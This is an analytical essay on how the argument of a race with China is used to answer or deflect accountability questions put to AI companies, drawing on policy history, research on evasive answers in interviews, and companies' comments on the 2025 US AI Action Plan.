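# The Race With China as an Answer to Questions About AI Companies' Accountability

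## Origins of the race argument and the questions it is used to answer

The race argument is the claim that the United States should avoid a domestic rule, cost or delay because it would help China take the lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Technology executives, investors and politicians often make this argument when someone asks what AI companies owe people in the United States.

An early example comes from April 10, 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified before the US Senate about privacy after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of tens of millions of Americans. Zuckerberg said of facial recognition that American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* called this a slightly odd point for a privacy hearing. Zuckerberg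 left his notes on the table during a break, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of them. One entry, which began "Break Up FB?", read: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

Facebook also had answers that did not involve China. According to BloombergQuint's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup*, the notes also answered a charge of monopoly by citing the company's small share of a much bigger advertising market and the choices open to consumers and marketers. Senator Dick Durbin asked about Facebook's efforts to carve out exceptions to an Illinois law on biometric privacy. In a written reply printed in the U.S. Senate's hearing record, the company argued, without mentioning China, that its own uses of facial recognition, such as catching impersonators, differed from the finger scans at grocery stores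 that had worried Illinois legislators.

Four accountability questions, about what an AI company owes people at home, recur in US politics. People ask what a company must do to show that its models are safe. Writers, artists and publishers ask whether it may train those models on their work without permission or payment. The answer depends largely on fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses. Workers ask what a company owes them if its products replace them. Residents of towns near new data centers ask who will pay for the power lines and bear the other local burdens.

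The race argument can be a substantive answer to such a question or a deflection. It is substantive when competition with China changes the right answer. For example, if breaking up Facebook would give Chinese companies something that matters to American security, that counts against the breakup. It is a deflection when it changes the subject and leaves the question unanswered, whether or not the speaker is sincere. Zuckerberg's note on the breakup could have served as either. It states a consequence without giving a reason to expect it, and it doesn't address whether Facebook had too much power over its users and competitors.

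The companies that now face these questions include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and military contractors such as Palantir also speak for the industry. Congress writes federal law and holds hearings, while the White House issues orders and steers export policy. State legislatures also write AI laws. The industry calls these differing state laws a patchwork, because a company must obey them at the same time. Many companies want preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

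### From China's 2017 plan to the 2025 Action Plan

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of the argument. Lu covers much of the same history for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It starts in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles noticed at once. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

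In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) acknowledged that talk of an AI race reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's ambitions. They warned that both the rhetoric and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict.

The argument gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the commission's warning that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". The commissioners wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI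 providers, and tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology abroad. They also called the concentration of the AI industry in a few big firms a threat to American competitiveness. This was nearly the reverse of Zuckerberg's note, because it made competition with China a reason to worry about the size of American technology companies.

Under President Joe Biden, the argument served mainly to justify restrictions. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first. In October 2022 the administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. Officials grew more concerned after ChatGPT was released the following month. According to Transformer, the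 idea spread among them that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

If all three are true, most other concerns look small, and some officials seem to have reasoned that way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a January 2025 passage in which two Axios reporters described their background conversations with Biden's senior staff. The officials had talked about ethics, misinformation and job loss, but every move was aimed at keeping China from getting there first, and "Nothing else matters, they basically said." The wording is the reporters' paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of official policy. It does show officials using the race argument to set accountability questions aside, in a government that had no AI product to sell.

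The Biden administration had treated competition with China as a reason to limit what American chipmakers could sell, but Donald Trump's administration treated it as a reason to free American AI developers from rules. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

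Democrats also used the language of a race. Within days of the DeepSeek release, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). In May 2025 the Senate held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both the Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China"). Altman, a witness at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

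In July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and opened the text by declaring that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Its measures included removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging state AI regulation and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. One Chinese participant pointed out that the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

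The argument was still in use in August 2026, eight years after Zuckerberg's Senate testimony, when he wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line and Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The argument as a shield

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described the race argument as a defense against regulation well before the Action Plan. It noted the "AI arms race" as a theme in 2019, and in a 2023 analysis it explained how companies and their allies were using that theme against two kinds of law.

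One use of the race argument was to oppose antitrust action. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that people worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security dangers it saw in several House antitrust bills. Twelve former senior defense officials then signed a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that were linked to, or had received money from, the big technology companies.

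When Congress considered a federal data privacy bill in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill could hurt American companies while the country was "in a global race with China" for leadership in AI.

AI Now replied that China was regulating too. Beijing had acted against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and had a growing body of data protection law. Sandberg's prediction has therefore held up poorly insofar as it assumed that China leaves its companies alone, although fining a company is much less drastic than breaking it up. In his July 2021 competition order, Biden went further and rejected the reasoning itself, holding that the country should respond to foreign monopolies by increasing competition at home, not by tolerating domestic monopolies.

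The institute provides good evidence of who said what. Its evidence of the argument's effect is weaker, since a bill can fail for many reasons. The institute also calls the antitrust version of the argument cynical, which is a claim about motive that quotations can't settle. Some of the lobby group's points were specific enough to deserve a specific answer. For example, the group said a bill would have limited mergers by American companies while leaving foreign rivals free to make them. If so, a lawmaker would want to know how much that difference in treatment mattered.

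*When the Chips Are Down* extends this history to policies that help companies more directly. Lu writes in Transformer that the industry has used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In 2024 a website with funding from Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has made a similar argument about copyright. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who begin a conversation in favor of regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and end by saying that "we need to beat the Chinese".

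These accounts come from critics, who have their own interest in the case they make. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic that earlier, as Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups behind Biden's approach to China. Lu discloses this. Other scholars give companies a less central role. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since governments had their own reasons to fear a Chinese lead and companies found that fear useful.

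Many people who make the argument clearly believe it, and Lu grants that some make it out of legitimate concern. Biden's officials made it in private as well as in public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and he cites this as a reason for tighter chip controls, which would mean more regulation of the industry's suppliers. The argument also costs some companies money. The AI Now Institute observed in 2025 that Nvidia and the software company Oracle had both objected to export rules based on it, because the rules close off a large market.

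### Three races under one name

Speakers use "the race" for at least three contests, and a rule that matters to one may be irrelevant to another.

The most dramatic race is the one to build the most capable model and, eventually, AGI. Biden's officials had this race in mind, as did the congressional commission that in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also meant this race when he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Coming first is all that matters in it, because the winner is supposed to gain a permanent advantage.

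A race for adoption has no such finish line. David Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", the stack being the full set of chips, models and software. On this view, market share matters more than a few months' lead in capability. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations focuses on adoption at home. In the council's *The AI Trilemma* (2026), he argues that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

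The military race is to adopt AI in the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Procurement, training and doctrine decide this race as much as model quality does, so a country could lead in chatbots and still fall behind militarily.

Sacks moves from one meaning to another. When he defended the end of Biden's order, he cited DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model good enough to show that "the race was very competitive", which is a point about capability. When he defines victory, he speaks of adoption. A person can consistently hold both views, since better models tend to win more users. But a strong Chinese model shows only that the contest in capability is close, and doesn't establish whether safety duties on American developers would lose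 them customers abroad.

The policy can even reverse depending on which race is meant. If the race is to AGI, selling advanced chips to China helps the rival, and Amodei is right to oppose it. If the race is for adoption, the sale wins a customer when a Chinese company runs its models on American chips, which is roughly what Sacks and Nvidia have argued. The meaning of the race also affects accountability questions. A duty to pay authors for training data might slow the next frontier model, depending on the price, but it would do very little to stop the Pentagon from using the models it can already buy.

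## How to tell a relevant answer from an evasive one

Whichever race a speaker means, a listener still has to work out whether the reply addressed the question or deflected it, changing the subject and leaving it unanswered. In 1992 the interviewer Sam Donaldson pressed Al Gore, then running for vice president, about his changed position on federal funding for abortion. During a commercial break, Gore's media adviser suggested that he reply, "I want to talk today about the new direction" that Gore and Bill Clinton had in mind for the country.

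In *Answers and evasions* (2001), the sociologist Clayman, who studied more than 100 American and British news interviews, distinguishes two ways of resisting a question: giving less than the interviewer called for, and saying things the interviewer did not call for. A deflection does both, so an executive who answers fully and then talks about China has not deflected the question. Neither has one who says "No comment," since that withholds the answer but doesn't change the subject.

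Several other kinds of reply resemble a deflection, including the trade-off argument. Suppose a parent asks whether the diesel generators at a planned data center will pollute the air around a school, and the company's representative says, "Yes, on the days when they run, but the country needs this site open by next year." The representative admits the harm but claims that preventing it would do more harm. The parent may be furious but has an answer and can dispute it.

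A speaker can also shift the focus of a discussion honestly, by doing so openly and giving a reason. In 1985 an interviewer suggested to Senator Howard Metzenbaum that corporate mergers were drifting toward monopoly. Metzenbaum briefly replied that some were not, then told viewers that "the real concern" was one the program hadn't yet addressed, which was what large mergers did to consumers, shareholders and communities. Viewers could see that he had changed the focus and could judge his reason. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) similarly distinguishes openly opting out of a question from evading it, in which case the audience may not realize the question went unanswered.

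A deflection doesn't have to use a red herring, which is a point with no bearing on the question. Competition with China may be relevant to whether to build the data center, but mentioning it tells the parent nothing about the air. A deflection also differs from a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes to be false. A lie can answer the question completely ("There are no generators"), whereas a deflection can be entirely true without answering it.

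Computer scientists who build programs to detect evasion define their terms more narrowly. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) uses nine labels, including "dodging" for ignoring the question altogether and "deflection" for starting on topic and then making a different point without answering the question.

### Research on evasive answers

In 1993 the psychologists Bull and Mayer published a classification of the ways politicians avoid direct replies in interviews. Bull later expanded it to 12 main categories and 35 subcategories, according to *You're Important, Jeremy, but Not That Important* (Waddle and Bull, 2020). These include attacking the interviewer, ignoring the question and answering a modified version of it. When Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and John Major avoided a question, they most often made a political point instead, Bull reports in *The evasive communicative style of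 Theresa May*. The race argument usually belongs in that category when someone uses it to deflect.

Bull classifies a response by how much of the requested information it gives. A reply explicitly gives what the interviewer asked for, a non-reply gives none of it, and partial, implied and interrupted answers fall in between. In *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003), Bull reports that British party leaders replied to 46 percent of questions in 33 television interviews from 1987 to 1992. Waddle and Bull found a reply rate of 38 percent across 873 questions in the 2015 and 2017 election campaigns. Three non-politicians, including Princess Diana and Monica Lewinsky, averaged 79 percent. At Prime Minister's Questions in the House of Commons, Theresa May replied to 11 percent of the questions from the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn. Such rates can exaggerate evasion because Waddle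 and Bull counted a repeated question as a new one, so avoiding one question four times counts as four failures to reply.

Whether people answer a question also depends on how it is asked. The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues proposed that people equivocate when every reply would hurt them but they still have to say something. Bull tested this idea on the 2001 British election, in which the party leaders took questions from both voters and professional interviewers. The leaders replied to 73 percent of the voters' questions and 47 percent of the interviewers'. No safe reply existed for 58 percent of the interviewers' questions, compared with 19 percent of the voters'. For instance, David Dimbleby asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. "Yes" would have damaged Blair's government and "no" would have been hard to believe, so Blair said he was "not proud" of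 them.

This wasn't an experiment, and the leaders may have just been more careful with voters, but it is still a good reason to ask accountability questions plainly. An executive can more easily give a direct answer to "Who pays?" than to "Why are you robbing this town?"

Listeners often fail to notice when a speaker answers a different question. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, ran four experiments with a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The moderator had asked him about health care in one version and about illegal drug use in another. Afterward, viewers picked the moderator's question from a list of four. In the first experiment, with 333 participants, 88 percent of viewers without special instructions chose correctly when he had been asked about health care, but only 39 percent did when he had been asked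 about drugs. Among viewers told to watch for whether the speakers answered the question, 69 percent correctly identified the drugs question.

Listeners caught a dodge more easily when the answer was further from the question. In the second experiment, with 243 listeners, the researchers added a version in which the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker still talked about health care. Seventy percent remembered that question, compared with 54 percent for the one about drugs. They also rated the speaker lower on liking, trust, honesty and ability, giving him 2.75 on a six-point scale, against 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he was asked about drugs and talked about health care. In the third experiment, people rated him lower for answering the right question with a lot of "um"s than for answering the wrong one smoothly. In the fourth, keeping the drugs question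 on the screen during his answer raised the share who could identify it afterward from 39 percent to 88 percent.

These results matter for the race argument because its subject is often close to that of the question. "Would a testing law slow us down?" is about as close to "Did you test this model?" as health care is to drugs. The exact percentages are less reliable, partly because a quarter of guesses among four options would be right. Correct recall after the same switch from drugs to health care also ranged from 25 to 67 percent among people who were neither told to watch for dodges nor shown the question on the screen.

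*Politicians* (Fradera, 2017) describes later experiments by the communication researcher David Clementson that make dodging look riskier. Two groups of 200 Americans, one of students and one with an average age of 57, watched a reporter interview an actor they believed was a politician. They trusted him less if he switched topics or said "no comment". The two sets of findings are consistent if a dodge reduces trust mainly when people notice it.

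A related tactic is whataboutism, in which a government answers criticism by accusing its critic of similar faults. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin, 2024) reports survey experiments in which whataboutism lowered Americans' approval of their own government's position. The reply "China is worse" accuses a third party, not the critic, so those results may not apply to it.

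People also see evasion where there is none. Clementson examined 810 question-and-answer sequences from the US presidential debates of 1996 to 2012. Democrats accused an opponent of evasion 26 times and Republicans 25 times, according to Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don’t usually dodge tough questions*. Intagliata reports in *Candidates Tend to Not Dodge Questions* that two thirds of the accusations had no merit. Roundabout answers are easy to misjudge. Clayman cites a British politician who, asked about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits, attacked the existing system at length before he got to the attractions. A clip of his first sentences would have looked like a dodge, so a fair judgment considers the whole reply, including any written follow-up.

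It is safer to judge whether someone answered a question than to name the type of evasion, because even trained annotators find it hard to agree on the type. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a collection of 3,756 exchanges from White House interviews. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its annotators reached 0.64 on whether a response was clear and 0.48 on which of the nine labels it deserved. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that three annotators chose three different labels in 33 of 308 test cases. Software has the same difficulty. In a competition that Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues ran for 124 teams (*SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026), the best programs scored 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on the type of evasion.

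Nearly all of this evidence, including the 3,574 Romanian examples in *PolERo* (2026), concerns politicians. Technology executives at a hearing face similar pressures, but a company that sends written comments to a government has weeks to choose its words and faces no interviewer who can repeat the question.

### Why motive can be left aside

The parent who asked about the generators has no answer, whether the representative was hiding something or was honestly preoccupied with China. Believing a reason doesn't make it relevant. Biden's officials seem to have believed the race argument, but a listener would still need to know what it had to do with job losses or misinformation.

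Accusing a speaker of bad faith also starts a dispute about the speaker's character, which the speaker may win. Clementson and Wenqing Zhao ran experiments in which an interviewer from a politically hostile outlet accused a politician of deceptively dodging a question. The University of Georgia's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* reports that the politician's own supporters then trusted him more. "You haven't said who pays" is easier to check than "you are trying to mislead us", and harder to dismiss as an insult.

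### The five tests

A listener can check a reply that invokes China with five questions:

1. Relevance: Would the right answer change if China were not competing?
2. Size: Does the speaker say how much delay or cost is at stake?
3. Fit: Is the exemption that the speaker wants no wider than the harm claimed?
4. Remainder: Does the speaker also answer the original question, such as who pays or who is liable?
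5. Consistency: Does the speaker keep the argument when it costs him something?

Relevance and remainder are the most useful tests for telling a substantive use of the race argument from a deflection. A speaker who fails both has changed the subject and left the question unanswered. If the speaker passes the relevance test but fails the remainder test, the race is a real reason, but part of the question still needs an answer.

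How much a relevant argument justifies depends on the size of the delay and on whether the proposed change fits the complaint. "Delay" can mean two weeks or two years. A rough range is enough, but without any estimate nobody can weigh the delay against the harm the rule would prevent. If a company complains that two agencies require the same test, that is a reason to drop one of the tests, not both.

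Consistency is the weakest evidence of the five, since a hypocrite can make a sound argument. It is still useful because companies know their own costs and schedules much better than legislators do. If a company accepts a loss for the sake of the race, that is some evidence that the stakes are as high as it claims. If it drops the argument once a rule threatens its own sales, legislators have reason to ask for independent figures. Sometimes there is a good explanation for an apparent inconsistency. For example, a chipmaker might want light rules at home and free exports to China because it thinks the race is over whose technology is most widely adopted.

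### Three invented replies

The exchanges below are invented; real ones, over copyright, safety testing and data centers, come in later sections.

A utility must build a $60 million power line to serve a $10 billion data center, and a resident asks at a town meeting who will pay for the line. The company's representative replies, "We are in a race with China, and whoever has the computing power will win it. This project can't wait."

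The representative's reply deflects the resident's question. The power line would cost $60 million even without Chinese competition, and someone would still have to pay for it. The race may be a reason to build quickly, but it is no reason to charge households instead of the company. The representative doesn't say how many months the project would lose if the company paid, and it might not lose any. If delay is the harm, a faster permit would help, whereas a free power line would only save the company a lot of money. If every month matters, the company has a strong reason to pay for the line and end the dispute, so haggling over the bill until winter would suggest that the project can wait. The representative could have answered the resident by adding, "We will pay the full cost, even if we close early."

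In the next exchange, a senator asks an executive whether the company tested a model, before releasing it, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The executive replies, "We take safety very seriously, Senator. But if Washington ties us up in months of testing, China will get there first."

Competition with China has no bearing on whether the company ran the test. The executive has instead answered whether the law should require tests, a question on which competition may well matter. By saying "months," he begins to indicate how large the effect would be, although he doesn't say which tests take months or how close the Chinese developers are. His objection fits the question poorly, because the senator named one danger and he objects to testing in general. Saying that the company takes safety seriously doesn't give a test result, so the original question remains entirely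 unanswered. To check his consistency, the senator could ask whether the company has ever held back a finished model for commercial reasons, such as the date of a product launch. If it has, a few weeks' delay can't always be decisive.

This too is a deflection, though it contains the start of a reasonable argument against a testing law. A franker executive might have said, "No. The test would have taken six weeks, and we decided that the lead was worth more than what we would have learned." Many people would find that alarming, but it is a trade-off argument, and the senator could ask what the decision was based on.

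Finally, a regulator asks a developer whether its model weights are safe from theft. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company's head of security replies:

"We can keep ordinary criminals from stealing our model weights, but a determined Chinese intelligence service could probably get in, and the theft would save Chinese developers about a year of work. Fixing this will take nine months and $200 million, which we will pay. Until then, we would like to give you our security plans in confidence instead of publishing them. We have postponed two data centers abroad because we couldn't protect the weights there. If a theft harms our customers in the meantime, we are liable."

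Here competition with China changes the right answer. Security that is good enough against thieves looking for money may be far too weak against a rival state that wants this particular model. If China dropped out, the standard would be lower, but the answer still would not be a simple yes, because other states steal too. The head of security answered the question in her first sentence and also said who would bear the losses. The regulator can check the year, the nine months and the $200 million. The exemption covers only publication and ends when the repairs are finished, and the regulator stays fully informed throughout. The postponed data centers cost the company revenue, which is evidence that it takes the threat seriously.

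The reply uses the race argument substantively, though the regulator doesn't have to accept it. He might doubt the nine months, or decide that the company should stop training more capable models until it can guard them. If the head of security had said only that America must stay ahead of China, she would have been deflecting too.

### Two objections

The race with China is relevant to a policy question only if the policy would affect competitiveness enough to change the right answer. Every policy has some effect. If the company pays $60 million for a power line, it has $60 million less to spend on chips, but the line costs only 0.6 percent as much as the data center. The race would be relevant to who should pay for the line if the company could show that this charge would stop the project and that the project mattered to the country's position. Spreading the cost over all the utility's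 customers also has a small effect on competitiveness, because it raises the expenses of local factories, some of which compete with Chinese ones.

The objection is more serious when small delays add up. Twenty rules that each take a week to comply with, one after another, delay a model by almost five months. A developer can fairly complain about that total. The complaint is a reason to remove the rules that cause the most delay for the least protection, but the developer still has to show that the rule under discussion is one of them.

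Officials who cite China as a reason for more regulation should face the same tests as companies. If listeners applied the tests only to companies, they would favor regulation, because they would require estimates from the company and none from the people who want the rule. An official who wants tighter export controls, for example, should say how long they would hold China back and whether they are broader than necessary. A company can also pass the tests without accepting a new rule. The franker executive answered the senator's question while defending a decision not to test, and he might persuade the Senate that no law is necessary.

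The tests do rest on one value judgment, that people affected by a company's conduct deserve an answer when they ask about it. Clayman notes that people treat answering as a basic moral obligation in ordinary conversation as well as in interviews. But answering doesn't require accepting whatever a question assumes. When an interviewer asked the British miners' leader Arthur Scargill how his Marxism differed from a colleague's communism, Scargill objected that the press called him a Marxist and he had never called himself one. An executive who is asked "Why did you let your model help terrorists?" can likewise reply that the model didn't help them, and give the evidence.

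## What companies ask for in the name of the race

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on its AI Action Plan. By late April it had published 10,068 responses from companies, trade groups, universities and thousands of private citizens. The plan grew out of an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that brought up China was on topic. Because the responses put each company's requests in writing, readers can still check whether a request fits the harm the company describes and whether the company says how large that harm would be.

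Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, sort all 10,068. Sixteen came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else. The researchers discarded the other 485, including a plea for data centers in Utah, because the model had flagged them as unserious, off-topic or too vague. "Everyone else" includes private citizens and civil rights organizations, but also JPMorgan Chase and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies.

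The close reading found that companies agreed on little besides American leadership. Most wanted light regulation. Microsoft and IBM argued that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it, and favored voluntary standards. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put more weight on speed. The venture capital firms wanted the least regulation, and one, True Ventures, opposed making developers pay for harms that others cause with their products. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination by algorithms, whereas the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular bias audits and a way for injured people to get redress. The model labeled only one worldview in 463 responses from outside the industry. Most of those responses objected to AI altogether, and many called training on copyrighted work theft.

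The machine sorting is less reliable on the race argument. The researchers asked Gemini to give each response two of six labels, including "Accelerationist," "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk." They told it to choose "National Security Hawk" whenever a response stressed American leadership in the context of international competition, including any talk of a global AI race. The number of hawks therefore measures how many people used the language of a race, not what policies they wanted. A company that wanted tighter chip controls and one that wanted fewer state laws would both get this label if they mentioned the race. The researchers checked Gemini against a second model, and the two agreed on about 85 percent of these labels, but that was before the researchers added rules for ambiguous cases.

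### Hearings and evidence

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses testified for a total of about 15 hours. Leach sorted short passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that advances the country's values and interests. In Leach's view, this belief makes the companies harder to criticize.

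AI nationalism is much broader than the race argument. Only two of the people Leach quotes on this theme mention China. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's regulations, a warning that treats China as a bad example rather than a rival about to overtake the United States. Senator Chris Coons worried about the values built into Chinese AI, a concern that CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) also reported. The quotations from Sam Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery are about protecting innovation.

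The official transcript of the September 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), gives the context of two more of Leach's quotations. Leach quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal's remark that "AI is a form of expression" as part of the same theme, but Blumenthal was asking how to stop fake videos in elections without violating free speech. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, talked about "preserving the U.S. lead" at this hearing, not at the first one, where Leach places him. He was answering a question about limits on chip exports, and he imagined Singapore taking the lead.

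Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported regulation at the same hearing. He said developers should need a license before releasing the most advanced models, much as Boeing needs the government to certify a new plane. Leach is right that witnesses often appealed to national success, but the hearings are weaker evidence that they used China to avoid regulation.

Companies support what they tell the government about AI with fewer sources than other organizations do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They left out comments shorter than two pages. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society organizations and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses.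 Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses relied mostly on websites.

Some companies may leave it to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, to document claims. A company also needs no citation to describe its own costs. Tran and colleagues didn't check whether any claim was true or look specifically at claims about China. Still, a company that says a rule would make the country lose its lead is describing the world outside the company, and an official needs sources to check that claim. Tran and colleagues also point out that the industry often calls for "evidence-based policymaking."

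### OpenAI's five proposals

OpenAI's response to the White House shows how one company can tie many requests to China. Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, signed the 15-page document. Lehane (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and made five proposals:

| What OpenAI asked for | How Lehane tied it to China |
|---|---|
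| Relief from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| Easier sales of American AI to most countries, with China still barred | China will press its own AI on countries that need money for infrastructure |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same work anyway |
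| Public financing and faster permits for data centers and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Faster approval of AI tools for federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its own government and military |

Lehane also listed four strategic advantages that China had: its ability to marshal resources quickly, its Belt and Road program of financing infrastructure abroad, AI laws in American states, and copyright rules in democratic countries. OpenAI wanted to change the last two, so a legislator who accepted the list would already have accepted much of what OpenAI was asking for.

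The document gives very little evidence of how close the race is. Lehane wrote that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing," and cited DeepSeek's R1 model, but he gave no estimate in months and no source. Three of the five footnotes cite surveys of parents and students, one gives the source for the ages of ChatGPT users, and one notes that only Congress can override state laws. The figure for state regulation, 781 bills, is a count of proposals, not laws in force.

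The request about federal agencies is much more precise. Lehane wrote that federal security approval for online software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the usual commercial process, and that he saw no clear evidence that the longer review protected government data any better. He estimated that a temporary waiver could bring new tools to agencies about a year earlier, and the companies would still have to meet the government's monitoring requirements. An official can check those numbers, and the exemption would only address the delay. The request was a good one, but it hardly needed the race argument, because if Lehane was right, the government should have fixed the process even without a Chinese competitor.

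Lehane included technical standards that keep AI safe among OpenAI's principles, with developers "being held accountable when they don't" follow them. But the proposed federal partnership would be voluntary, and companies that joined would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane didn't say who would then hold developers accountable. Fear of falling behind might justify replacing many state rules with a single national one, but it doesn't explain why the national arrangement should be optional.

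### Opposite requests from the same premise

Other companies started from the same concern but asked for very different things. According to Carvão and colleagues, Anthropic asked for more regulation in several areas in its response to the White House. It argued that the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test AI systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. It also wanted stronger chip export controls, restrictions on exporting certain model weights, and agreements with countries where smuggling was likely.

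Meta called open-source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership." It opposed export controls on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and said such controls would help rivals like China. It wanted the federal government to promote these models abroad so that other countries would build on American technology. IBM and the internet company Cloudflare made similar arguments. Nvidia isn't among the 16 large companies whose responses the researchers counted, but at the 2023 hearing Dally cited America's lead as a reason to be cautious about restricting chip sales.

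These requests conflict. The government can't both require testing and follow OpenAI's preference for keeping it voluntary. It can't restrict the export of a model's weights and also let anyone in the world download them. The companies all agree that the United States should stay ahead, so that goal alone is no reason to favor one company's request over another's.

To justify its request, each company adds a second claim to the premise, often without stating it. Anthropic's position on chips assumes that China can't easily replace the ones it is denied. Nvidia's assumes that foreign customers can find other suppliers. Meta's position on open models assumes that the United States gains more from their spread than China gains from using them, while Anthropic's assumes that for some models China gains more. These are factual claims, and a legislator has to settle them before the race argument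 supports either side.

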